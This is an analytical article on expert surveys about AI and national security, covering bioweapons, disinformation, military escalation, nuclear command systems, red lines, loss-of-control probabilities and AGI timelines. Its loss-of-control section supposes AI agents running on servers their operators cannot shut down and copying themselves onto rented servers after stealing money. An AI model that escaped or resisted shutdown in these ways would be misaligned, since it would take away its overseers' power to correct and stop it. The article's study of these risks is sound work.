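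Some 64 percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI would worsen dual-use problems in biology, where the same knowledge can help make a vaccine or a weapon, compared with 41 percent for chemistry. In written answers, respondents singled out pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Unlike a chemical weapon, an infectious disease can keep spreading beyond the people it first reaches.

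The respondents broadly agreed that AI can already help to design pathogens, including variants not found in nature. Some found this alarming in itself, while others argued that design is the easy part, because an attacker still has to grow the pathogen, store it and spread it effectively. One respondent warned against assuming that AI's present limits will last.

AI that can only design pathogens mainly helps people who already have laboratories and trained staff. Production becomes less of a bottleneck if AI can also guide a beginner through growing and storing a pathogen, for example by explaining why a culture keeps dying. IST did not ask about design and production separately, so the 52 percent who said AI favours offence may have very different views about which step it makes easier.

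Respondents also disagreed about who poses the main threat. Some pointed to small groups, which could use AI in place of experts they cannot hire. Others pointed to state programmes, which have the facilities to produce a weapon on a large scale. People who think production is the main obstacle have more reason to worry about states, because states can already overcome it.

This disagreement affects which defences are worth paying for. When IST asked which single AI application would do most to reduce the threat, 36 percent chose monitoring for pathogens and early warning. Another 20 percent chose screening orders for synthetic DNA, and 20 percent chose developing medical treatments faster. Screening could stop a small group that has to buy DNA from a supplier, but a government that can make its own DNA could avoid it. Early warning would help against both, and against natural outbreaks,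 which may be one reason it came first.

### Disinformation and false intelligence

Of all respondents, 51 percent called hostile information operations using AI a high or critical threat to the integrity of decisions by national leaders. Only 8 percent called the threat low, and 10 percent were unsure.

When IST asked about specific threats, 60 percent of respondents put influence campaigns that AI runs by itself in their top three, more than chose any other threat. The survey item described AI that creates and adapts campaigns faster than anyone can counter them. For example, a system might post thousands of versions of a rumour about a bank, see which ones spread, and write more like them. Fake intelligence material came second at 55 percent, followed by a loss of confidence in genuine intercepted communications and images. Average scores for all three were similar, so influence campaigns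 led only narrowly.

Two of these threats mainly involve misleading officials and analysts, whereas people often think of disinformation as aimed at voters. A forged satellite image can do serious harm if it reaches a president during a crisis, even if the public never sees it. Once analysts know such forgeries are common, they may also hesitate to trust a real image.

In July 2026, Google briefly offered a tool on Google Earth that let anyone generate fake satellite images. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that fake images of fires on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, appeared within a day.

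They also cite an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab into Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train AI. Between November 2024 and November 2025, the archive's English-language material from a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda grew from 37 items to roughly 40,000. The lab also got an openly available model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, to reproduce a disinformation article from the Russian outlet RT almost word for word.

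Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call this investigation direct evidence for the mechanism behind all of the respondents' concerns about information operations, which seems too strong. It is good evidence that propaganda can enter training data and reappear in a model's output. But the threat respondents ranked first is AI creating and adapting campaigns by itself. We also can't tell from the archive's growth or the copied article how many people believed the propaganda.

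### Gaps in defence

IST also asked which gaps matter most in defending against AI threats. Speed of response came first at 59 percent, followed by legal and regulatory frameworks at 48 percent and coordination between government and business at 38 percent. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude that the main gaps are in institutions rather than technology.

Law and coordination are clearly institutional problems, but slow response is harder to classify. An agency may respond slowly because a decision needs several approvals, or because its software failed to detect the attack. The written answers support the institutional explanation. Respondents described a government months behind the latest technology and colleagues only now starting conversations that specialists had years ago. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." The mix of respondents may also have affected the result.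 Technology policy was their most common field of expertise, and software engineers might have named more technical gaps.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues connect the speed gap to the Pentagon's long-standing difficulty in turning prototypes into equipment that troops can use, and they mention recent US policies to adopt AI faster. But the survey asked about responding to AI threats, which is different from buying AI quickly. An agency that rushes unreliable software into service could give attackers more to exploit, and 39 percent of respondents ranked vulnerabilities in AI systems among their top three threats.

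Respondents also complained that the government cannot check for itself what AI systems can do. They said that senior officials include too few technical experts, that the government spends too little on testing, and that there is no reliable way to measure the most advanced models. Officials therefore depend on what AI companies tell them, and some respondents feared that companies would use this dependence to shape policy for profit.

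Respondents think their own community often misjudges what AI models can do, which makes the threat rankings less certain. Judging how much AI helps someone build a biological weapon, for example, depends on knowing what the models can do. Many said officials underestimate how fast AI is improving. Others said leaders overestimate current systems, or that companies' models often fail in national security work. If current models are less capable than officials believe, some kinds of misuse may be less urgent than the ranking suggests, though rapid improvement could soon change that.

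Respondents expected some organisations to benefit from AI defence much later than others. Large companies can buy the best tools and hire people to run them, while AI lowers the cost of attacking any organisation. Several hoped that AI would reduce the workload of overstretched staff at small utilities. At the launch event, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey, proposed a programme to give such defenders privileged access to AI security tools. Access alone may not be enough, because a small water company also needs someone who can install fixes without interrupting the water supply.

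## Do they expect AI to make war between states more likely?

Foreign policy experts and national security practitioners mostly expect AI to raise the risk of conflict between great powers, but only a minority expect such a conflict to be AI's main effect on war. In IST's survey, 54 percent of practitioners said AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, 7 percent said it would reduce that risk, and 27 percent were uncertain. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the 12 percent who chose "Other" generally thought the effect would depend on how countries use AI, which has the advantage, and how the strategic balance changes.

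CFR asked survey respondents whether AI in military systems makes great-power conflict more or less likely by 2035. Brandt and Segal report that respondents think it makes conflict more likely, because of risks such as losing control of autonomous systems, faster cyberattacks, and rushed decisions that lead to mistakes.

Those reasons closely match a list that respondents had in front of them. In CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, the questionnaire for the survey, they had to rank four sources of escalation risk:

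- autonomous weapons that humans do not control well enough
- spying and cyberattacks that AI makes faster
- signals from AI that a government misreads in a crisis
- reckless deployment of AI under competitive pressure

Respondents had to answer the question, and it had no option for other risks or for the view that AI poses little risk. We therefore can't tell how many would have thought of these dangers unprompted.

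### Higher risk without a forecast of war

When IST asked how AI will reshape conflict, the largest group of respondents, 32 percent, was unsure. New great-power conflict was expected by 23 percent, more frequent regional conflicts by 19 percent, and no significant change by 15 percent. If nearly everyone answered both this question and the one about US–China escalation, at least 31 percent of respondents said AI would raise the risk of US–China escalation but did not choose great-power conflict.

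These answers are compatible. A respondent who thinks AI raises the chance of a US–China war from 10 percent to 15 percent would say the risk is increasing and still consider war unlikely. Escalation also includes steps short of war. If two warships collide and the dispute grows from diplomatic protests to cyberattacks on ports, it has escalated even if neither navy fires a shot.

Each respondent apparently gave only one answer about how AI will reshape conflict, so the 23 percent excludes anyone who expects both great-power and regional wars but thinks regional ones are more likely. In total, 42 percent chose more conflict, either great-power or regional.

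These answers don't measure how much of the total risk of war comes from AI. In the Atlantic Council survey, 30 percent named war between major powers as the biggest threat to global prosperity, ahead of climate change at 17 percent. Among the respondents who expected another world war within ten years, 43 percent thought it would start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea, 25 percent in Eastern Europe and 13 percent in the Middle East. These experts already see many reasons for war in existing disputes, which AI could make harder to contain even though it didn't cause them.

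### Who will have advanced AI, and under what rules

The main forecasts in CFR's survey concern the conditions in which such disputes would occur. Respondents used a 100-point scale to estimate how coherent international AI governance will be in 2035. The scale runs from each major country having its own competing framework to all of them following common rules with enforcement. More than 80 percent of respondents put governance on the fragmented half of the scale, and 52 percent scored it below 30.

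They disagreed much more about who will be able to build the most advanced AI, which CFR calls frontier AI. About 46 percent expected this ability to stay concentrated, and 54 percent expected it to spread. On a scale from two or three actors to dozens, only 10 percent chose a score between 40 and 60. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, suggest that one group expects progress to keep depending on huge amounts of data and computing power, which few can afford, while the other expects breakthroughs that make frontier models smaller and cheaper.

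Forecasts also varied by age. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61 percent expected concentration, compared with 53 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 32 percent of those aged 65 and over, who were the largest group. If the age groups had been equal in size, about 49 percent of respondents would have expected concentration and 51 percent diffusion.

CFR combines the two forecasts into four possible futures. Since fewer than 20 percent of respondents expected coherent governance, we can work out the minimum share who expected each of the two fragmented futures:

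| Future | Frontier AI | Governance | Share expecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmented Multipolarity | Widely spread | Fragmented | At least 34% |
| Contested Hegemony | Concentrated | Fragmented | At least 26% |
| Regulated Bipolarity | Concentrated | Coherent | Under 20% together with Inclusive Governance |
| Inclusive Governance | Widely spread | Coherent | Under 20% together with Regulated Bipolarity |

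The disagreement about capabilities matters for preventing war. If only two or three countries have frontier AI, they could in principle negotiate limits on its military use, but limits will be harder to agree on and easier to evade if dozens of governments and companies have it.

CFR also asked how certain events would change these forecasts if they happened within three years:

| Event | Effect on who can build frontier AI | Effect on governance |
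|---|---|---|
| US–China conflict | 53% expected more concentration | 53% expected more fragmentation |
| Serious AI accident | More than 60% expected more concentration | More than 70% expected more coherence |
| Binding international treaty | 43% expected more concentration | More than 70% expected more coherence |
| Mass protests against AI | 54% expected minimal effect | 44% expected more coherence |

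More than 60 percent thought a government takeover of a leading AI lab would concentrate capabilities. More than 65 percent thought a major open-source release, or a group of poorer countries pooling their computing power, would spread them.

Asked what could produce a binding multilateral agreement, respondents most often named a deal between the United States and China. A serious crisis between the two countries could therefore end the talks most likely to produce rules, just when their armed forces most need those rules.

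In their article on the takeaways, Brandt and Segal write that more than 70 percent of respondents consider a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. This overstates the result, because respondents said what effect an accident would have and did not compare its likelihood with that of other triggers.

Respondents also doubted that governments would control AI. Only 5 percent thought domestic institutions such as courts and regulators would keep pace with it. Three-quarters expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over states, and nearly 70 percent thought AI labs and large technology firms would gain the most. A treaty between the United States and China might therefore depend on companies that neither government fully controls.

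AI's economic gains could also cause tension, since 68 percent of respondents expected them to go mainly to advanced economies or a few private actors. Sixty-four percent thought AI would have to become much less costly to build and run for poorer countries to benefit meaningfully.

### Decisions faster than commanders can follow

The top military concern in IST's survey was that AI will speed up operational decisions beyond human commanders' control. About 62 percent of respondents ranked this among their three most serious concerns. Fully autonomous weapons that kill without human authorization ranked second by average score, followed by adversaries' AI eroding US technological superiority. Respondents also worried about swarms of autonomous weapons overwhelming US defences and software failures causing unintended escalation.

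For example, suppose one country's software detects what looks like preparation for a missile strike and recommends moving launchers out of their bases. The rival's software detects the launchers moving and recommends dispersing its bombers, which looks to the first country like confirmation of an attack. Each recommendation could be reasonable given the data. But if commanders approve them within seconds, the two countries could be close to war before their leaders have spoken to each other.

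Armed forces already use AI to make decisions faster. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which helps the US military identify targets. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Earlier, American units using Maven had needed only 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell of more than 2,000.

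IST's respondents want many of these benefits. They saw the biggest military opportunities in cyber defence (73 percent) and intelligence analysis (61 percent), and only 2 percent saw no significant opportunity. When they wrote about what would help or hinder adoption, the most common theme was whether military staff understand AI. Many also complained that military data is stored in separate systems that can't share it, and about a quarter of those who wrote about obstacles blamed slow procurement. Several wanted the military to accept more failed experiments.

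These practitioners therefore want the military to adopt AI faster, but fear that AI will make decisions too fast. The military can adopt AI faster without rushing decisions if it buys tools quickly, tests them properly and leaves commanders time to think. Competition makes this harder, because a country that pauses to test may fear that its rival won't. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means getting AI to behave as its users intend. The policy is an example of the competitive pressure that CFR lists as an escalation risk.

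Misread signals could make the problem worse. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025), a Swedish organisation that studies catastrophic risks, warns that AI can give unpredictable results in situations unlike the data it learned from. Crises between nuclear powers are rare, so there is little real data on them, and software that performs well in years of exercises could still fail in its first real crisis.

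### Whether officers trust AI too much

A human commander is a safeguard only if they can recognise bad advice. Automation bias means relying too much on an automated system, for instance by accepting its recommendation despite contrary evidence. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a system's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement, and both can kill people. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

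Kahn and colleagues tested how future officers handle such advice. In May 2025, they surveyed 236 of the 529 cadets they had contacted at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had done the same experiment in 2022.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They had seven or ten seconds to look for three features, such as the shape of the tail, in partly obscured images. In most of the ten rounds, they then received advice labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong. The adviser was described either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested.

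| Switching rate | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Advice from AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public. They switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the advice came from AI or a human made no significant difference to either group. Kahn and colleagues see this as evidence that the cadets' trust is better calibrated and suggest that military training may help, though they say they can't prove it.

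Part of the difference has a simpler explanation. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent, which is about what guessing between two answers would produce. The public therefore had more reason to take advice. This doesn't explain the stronger evidence for good calibration, which is that the cadets paid more attention to testing. The public also took part before ChatGPT and similar tools became widespread.

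Even well-trained officers may find it hard to stay alert when a system is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A warning system's failure could therefore be especially dangerous if the system has worked for the previous ten years.

Senior officers have also taken part in an experiment on trust. In October 2023, Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them between 36 and 55 years old. They read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against a peer adversary. Each officer rated nine versions of the scenario, which randomly varied nine features:

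- whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space
- its purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
- its precision
- its degree of autonomy
- the number of civilian casualties
- the number of friendly troops saved
- its contribution to the mission
- who regulated it
- which other countries used it

This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature changes people's answers. Writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Lushenko noted that earlier studies of Australian and Korean soldiers were more descriptive than experimental, so they could not show what causes trust.

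Officers rated their trust in AI from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for intelligence collection and 0.66 for protecting forces, both higher than for strikes. Officers trusted AI more when humans kept some control and when international rules governed it.

*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) concluded from this work that service members question the merits of teaming up with AI. The scores seem to show less scepticism than that, since even the least precise systems scored above the neutral point of 0.5. Although the study is about strategic decisions, the scenario describes a new army technology, and its features include strikes and casualties. The results may therefore reflect trust in weapons more than how officers would treat AI advice on whether to go to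 war.

In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) warned that officers can approve AI systems they do not trust, and called this a serious problem. If this is right, surveys of trust are a poor guide to how often armed forces will use AI in a crisis.

### Nuclear weapons

Forty-two of IST's respondents, mostly specialists in defence or weapons of mass destruction, answered the section on nuclear weapons. IST asked them about adding current and near-term AI to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. Half were concerned, including 29 percent who thought the risks clearly outweigh the benefits. Another 21 percent (only nine people) were positive, and 29 percent were neutral or had mixed views.

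AI could be used in NC3 for tasks as different as sorting satellite images for an analyst and advising a president on whether to retaliate. Respondents had some trust in current AI for protective functions but very little for command authority. Several thought that systems whose reasoning people can trace might become trustworthy, but that generative models could not, because nobody would have time to check their output in a crisis.

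Sixty-two percent of respondents placed erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations among their top three risks, and the same share chose automation bias under time pressure. Limited transparency came next, at 52 percent. These risks could combine. For example, a system might wrongly report incoming missiles to officers who can't see what the warning is based on and have only minutes to decide whether to pass it on. If the system has always been right before, they may well believe it.

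In written answers, respondents feared an accident of this kind more than a deliberate nuclear attack. Some also mentioned spoofed data, in which someone feeds false information to a warning system. A nuclear war started this way would be accidental for the country that launches, although a hostile government or group could have caused it on purpose.

Respondents also worried about weaker nuclear states. A country that fears losing its leaders and weapons in a surprise attack might build a "dead hand", a system that can retaliate even after the leaders are dead. If AI controlled such a system, a malfunction could start a war that no leader had chosen.

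About 76 percent of respondents expected AI to affect nuclear deterrence or strategic stability, but they disagreed about how. Some thought it might reduce countries' reliance on nuclear weapons, and others thought it might strengthen deterrence. Seventy-two percent were at least moderately concerned about an arms race in AI for nuclear command, control and communications, and almost nobody thought the US government was prepared to manage AI in nuclear systems. They saw the clearest benefit in checking compliance with treaties, for instance by improving the monitoring needed for a ban on nuclear tests.

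When IST asked how arms control should deal with AI in nuclear systems, 72 percent of respondents supported confidence-building measures. Two governments might, for example, tell each other which parts of their warning systems use AI. Smaller majorities supported prohibiting specific uses (62 percent) and using AI to verify treaties (59 percent). Only 26 percent supported relying on informal norms alone.

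### Red lines and arms control

IST also asked all respondents which red lines, meaning uses of AI to forbid outright, they would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm:

| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| No autonomous AI control of NC3 | 89% |
| No AI starting military action that could trigger escalation between states | 70% |
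| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation of military operations | 65% |
| No lethal autonomous action without human authorization | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

Support for human control over nuclear use is nearly unanimous, but this red line would not require the United States to give anything up, because US policy already keeps AI out of launch decisions. In July 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language barring AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but left out a proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting.

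This red line also does little to prevent the accident that the nuclear respondents fear most. If a president orders a launch because of a false warning from AI, a human has still made the decision. Preventing such a launch would require rules for warning systems, such as a requirement to confirm an attack with sensors that do not depend on the same software.

Support for banning lethal autonomy was much lower, at 56 percent, even though respondents ranked it second among their military concerns. This may be because they fear an adversary's autonomous weapons but do not want the United States to give up its own. Some respondents would go further than IST's wording. One compared autonomous weapons that target people to weapons of mass destruction, and another wrote that there should be no fully autonomous lethal systems.

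Felton reports in *450 "Experts" Predict What The World Will Be Like In 2036* that 73 percent of the foreign policy experts in the Atlantic Council survey expect AI to make lethal decisions on the battlefield without a human involved in the decision. This is a forecast, so someone who wants to ban such weapons could have given the same answer. The sample also differs from IST's, so we can't tell how many people both expect these weapons and want to ban them.

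The two least popular red lines, on lethal autonomy and mass surveillance, largely overlap with a political dispute in the United States. Contract negotiations between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down in early 2026 over autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance. IST's survey opened a few months later, so some respondents may have seen these questions partly as a choice between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Surveillance may also have come last because it has little to do with escalation between states.

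Sixty-one percent of practitioners wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, while 10 percent were opposed and 17 percent were uncertain. In a question about diplomatic risks, 66 percent were concerned about the lack of international norms for military AI, more than about any other risk listed.

They support agreements without necessarily expecting them to work. They rated international coordination the least effective of IST's approaches to preventing an AI catastrophe, and CFR's respondents likewise predict weak governance. Fourteen people gave other answers on arms control, mostly conditional support. Some doubted that governments could design or enforce an agreement, and others wanted non-binding norms first. Enforcement would be hard. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite photographs, but a drone that waits for human approval may look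 identical to one that doesn't, and its owner might be able to turn one into the other with a software update.

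## How likely do they think loss of control is?

National security practitioners consider loss of control a serious possibility within ten years, but they disagree widely about how likely it is. IST asked for the probability that AI operates outside human control within that period. The median answer was 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents answered 10 percent or higher (Tkeshelashvili et al.).

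The median answer was 33 percent, but this was not a typical view because answers clustered towards the low and high ends. About a quarter of respondents gave 15 percent or less, and about a quarter gave 75 percent or more.

For comparison, the IR scholars in TRIP's May 2025 poll rated the likelihood of a US–China war within a decade at 29 out of 100 on average. The groups and question formats differ, but the practitioners seem to consider loss of control roughly as likely as a war that the Pentagon spends heavily to prepare for.

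Some accounts of the result are wrong. In its press release, the Institute for Security and Technology wrote that 33 percent of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control, which confuses the median probability with a share of respondents. The share who think it is more likely than not must be between about 25 percent (those who answered 75 or more) and 50 percent (since half answered 33 or less). Mauro quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying at the launch that respondents are "very confident" AI will operate outside human control, but half of them put the probability at 33 percent or less. The headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, is more careful.

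### What "outside human control" may have meant

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has described the loss-of-control question in two ways. In the survey report, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write only of AI operating outside human control. IST's press release adds "with no way to regain it", which is much stricter. If an AI agent ran for a weekend on servers its operators couldn't shut down, and they stopped it on Monday, that would count under the first description but not the second. The same person could therefore reasonably answer, say, 80 percent to one and 5 percent to the other.

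In written answers, some respondents described a slower process, in which people hand over so much work to AI that they can no longer supervise it. One worried about "what redundancies AI silently eliminated, and what human skills atrophied". This process resembles the gradual ceding of agency that 39 percent of respondents ranked among their top three threats. Others wrote about AI systems with the wrong objectives behaving in unexpected ways, or the government losing oversight of the systems it uses.

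Different readings of "loss of control" could partly explain why answers clustered at both ends. Respondents who counted any temporary escape would probably give a high number, and after the incidents of summer 2026 might say loss of control had already happened. Those who pictured a permanent loss of control over powerful systems would probably give a lower number.

Respondents also disagreed about the risk itself in their written answers. Some thought loss of control improbable, or argued that people can still manage systems that have no will of their own. Others considered it one of the most serious and underrated risks. We can't tell how much of the gap between 15 and 75 percent comes from disagreement about AI and how much from different readings of the question.

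### Catastrophe and extinction

Respondents gave much lower probabilities for the worst outcomes. When the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, 26 percent of respondents chose a probability of 10 percent or higher, and 40 percent chose 5 percent or higher. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that most respondents chose 1 percent to under 5 percent, but may mean only that this was the most common range, because the 60 percent who chose less than 5 percent include those who chose less than 1 percent. A majority put the probability that AI causes human extinction within the next 50 years at less than 1 percent.

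These answers are compatible with a 33 percent chance of losing control, because AI could escape control without killing many people. An AI agent that steals money and copies itself onto rented servers might be very expensive to stop, but it wouldn't necessarily kill anyone. Extinction would require everyone to die, which may be why respondents gave it lower probabilities even though the question covered a longer period.

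The catastrophe question also covers more than loss of control. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed 10 million people, the AI would have done what they wanted. Some respondents might also count a nuclear war started by a false warning from AI. Since 72 percent ranked misuse among their top three threats, many probably had an engineered pandemic or something similar in mind. The 26 percent therefore includes people who worry about misuse or war but may think a rogue AI system is unlikely to kill millions.

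### Why the two medians cannot be divided

It would be useful to know how likely respondents think a catastrophe is if AI does escape human control. A tempting shortcut is to divide the median estimate for catastrophe by the median estimate for loss of control. This doesn't work, even if both questions cover the same period and only uncontrolled AI can cause a catastrophe. In this invented example, three people make both estimates:

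| Invented respondent | Chance of loss of control | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe if control is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 3% | 3 ÷ 4 = 75% |
| B | 30% | 24% | 24 ÷ 30 = 80% |
| C | 80% | 2% | 2 ÷ 80 = 2.5% |
| Median | 30% | 3% | 75% |

The median for catastrophe comes from A and the median for loss of control comes from B, so dividing one by the other doesn't show how likely any of the three thinks a catastrophe would be if control were lost. The result is 3 ÷ 30, or 10 percent, which none of them believes, and two of them think a catastrophe would be likely.

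The scope of IST's questions creates further problems. The one on loss of control covers ten years, while the one on catastrophe runs to 2050 and includes misuse. Even for a single respondent, dividing the second answer by the first gives only an upper limit on how likely they think it is that losing control within ten years would lead to a catastrophe before 2050. If someone answers 33 percent for loss of control and 3 percent for catastrophe, that limit is about 9 percent, if the answers are consistent. The person may think it much less likely if most of the 3 percent comes from engineered pandemics.

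The Institute for Security and Technology has invited other researchers to analyse its data, so they could work out this limit for each respondent. Researchers could get a better answer in a future survey by asking respondents directly how likely a catastrophe is if AI escapes control.

### Compton and the idea of an acceptable risk

IST also wanted to know how much risk practitioners would accept. In the foreword to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' report, the retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, trace this idea to the physicist Arthur Compton. By their account, Compton had to work out in 1942 how likely the first atomic bomb was to set the atmosphere on fire and kill everyone, to decide whether the project should continue. Shanahan and Reiner wanted to find a "Compton Constant" for AI, meaning how policymakers weigh the risk of losing control against the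 benefits of advanced systems.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper by the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defined the Compton constant more narrowly, as the probability that powerful AI escapes human control. The news article *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence or risk it* reported Tegmark's call for AI companies to calculate this probability. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which funded IST's survey.

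Tegmark and the students add that the chance of keeping control shrinks each time someone takes the risk again. For example, if each new AI system had an independent 1 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that none of 50 escaped would be about 60 percent.

The story about Compton is less solid than the foreword suggests. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) contains an interview with Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division. Bethe recalled that in 1942 Edward Teller raised the danger that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that could spread the reaction. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, went to tell Compton. Bethe meanwhile calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely", and Teller and Oppenheimer soon accepted this.

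Philip Ball gives a slightly different account in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, dating Oppenheimer's visit to July 1943. He also describes a later report in which Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin found no danger, even assuming very high temperatures.

The famous odds of igniting the atmosphere come from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, and later writers disagree about what they were. Horgan writes that Compton approved the test after calculating a chance slightly below one in three million. According to Nautilus, Compton set three in a million as the limit for going ahead. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* gives three in 100,000 and calls the story apocryphal. Bethe said Buck had misunderstood Compton and that igniting the atmosphere was impossible.

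The comparison with AI is imperfect. Physicists could settle Teller's question because they understood how nuclei fuse and how quickly hot air loses energy. Nobody has a comparable theory of when an AI system will escape control, so IST's respondents had to rely on judgement. Their answer options also couldn't single out a limit as strict as Compton's supposed three in a million, because the lowest range, below 1 percent, included limits more than three thousand times looser.

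### Whether the risk exceeds their own limit

IST asked what chance of catastrophe society should tolerate for the sake of the economic and strategic gains from AI leadership:

| Highest acceptable chance of catastrophe | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Below 1 percent | 35% |
| 1 percent to under 5 percent, or another answer | About 15% |
| 5 percent to under 20 percent | About 14% |
| 20 percent or higher | 12% |
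| Too uncertain to name a limit | 24% |

The two approximate figures are calculated from the shares that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report.

The least cautious 12 percent would apparently accept at least a one in five chance of 10 million deaths. Some of them may think that falling behind China would be more dangerous. Others may have found it hard to connect a percentage with that many deaths. The 24 percent who named no limit may doubt that such a decision can be reduced to a single number, or may not know what their limit is.

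Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then compared each person's limit with the same person's estimate of the risk. Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave a concrete answer to both questions:

| Estimated risk compared with own limit | Share of the 56 | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

Adding the first two groups gives the survey's most widely publicised result, that 61 percent put the risk at or above the level they accept. That is about 34 of the 56 people who put numbers on both questions, or 31 percent of everyone who took the survey. The 56 are not a random sample, and they may have thought more about catastrophic risk than the other respondents. Even a random sample of that size from a large profession would have a margin of error of about 13 points in each direction, so the true figure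 could be slightly below half.

Only 45 percent of respondents put the risk in a higher range than their limit. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues nevertheless write in one place, and repeat in a chart heading in the appendix, that most respondents believe the risk already exceeds their personal threshold. There is a majority only if the nine people who put the risk in the same range as their limit are also counted.

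Those nine could think the risk is either above or below the level they would accept. Someone who estimates the risk at 4 percent and would accept 2 percent gives the same range for both answers, and so does someone who estimates 2 percent and would accept 4. The difference can be even larger in the lowest range. A respondent could estimate the risk at 0.5 percent, which is 5,000 times the one in a million they would accept, and still choose that range for both.

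The share of respondents who find the risk unacceptable also depends on the question's wording. In their main text, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say respondents named the maximum risk that society should accept. Under that wording, a risk equal to the limit is still acceptable, and the right total is probably closer to 45 percent. The caption of their chart instead describes ranges of risk at which pursuing AI leadership would be unacceptable. Under that wording, a risk in the chosen range is already too high, and the 61 percent would be the right total.

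Low limits probably explain much of the result. The most common limit was below 1 percent, so many respondents could exceed theirs by putting the risk at only 2 or 3 percent. They can think a catastrophe is unlikely and still find even a small chance of 10 million deaths unacceptable for the sake of AI leadership, much as regulators would ground an airliner with a 1 percent chance of crashing.

The question also didn't separate loss of control from other possible causes of catastrophe, such as misuse. But Mauro quotes Tkeshelashvili as telling the launch event that over half of respondents put the risk of humans losing control of AI, with a possible catastrophe, at or above the level they accept.

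### When they expect human-level AI and beyond

Most respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) survey expect AGI-like systems within a decade. Their median best guess was 2032, with 63 percent expecting such systems by that year and 80 percent by 2035. The median year by which respondents were 90 percent sure the systems would arrive was 2040. Their median best guess for the move from AGI-like to ASI-like systems was 2038.

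Tkeshelashvili and colleagues put the median gap between the two at five years, although the medians are six years apart. Both figures can be right, because the median of respondents' individual gaps need not equal the gap between the medians. For the same reason, the medians for catastrophe and loss of control can't be divided to find the median ratio between them.

Twenty of the 111 respondents (18 percent) said the second transition would never occur. If IST left them out when it calculated the median of 2038, the median for all respondents would be later. About 81 percent expected the transition within ten years of AGI. If that share also refers to all 111 respondents, almost everyone who expects ASI-like systems expects them within ten years of AGI.

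The ten-year window for loss of control ends in 2036, two years before the median date for ASI-like systems, so many respondents must think AI could escape control without being far more capable than people. This view is more plausible if they were thinking of temporary escapes or gradual dependence. IST's definitions also include AGI-like systems with little autonomy, which might match human experts in every field but act only when asked. A forecast of AGI by 2032 therefore doesn't imply that such systems will act on their own.

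According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, these dates are close to those of professional forecasters. But one of their two comparisons is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "weakly general" AI, a lower bar than human-level ability in all domains. If practitioners expect the harder achievement at about the same time, they are predicting faster progress than Metaculus forecasters.

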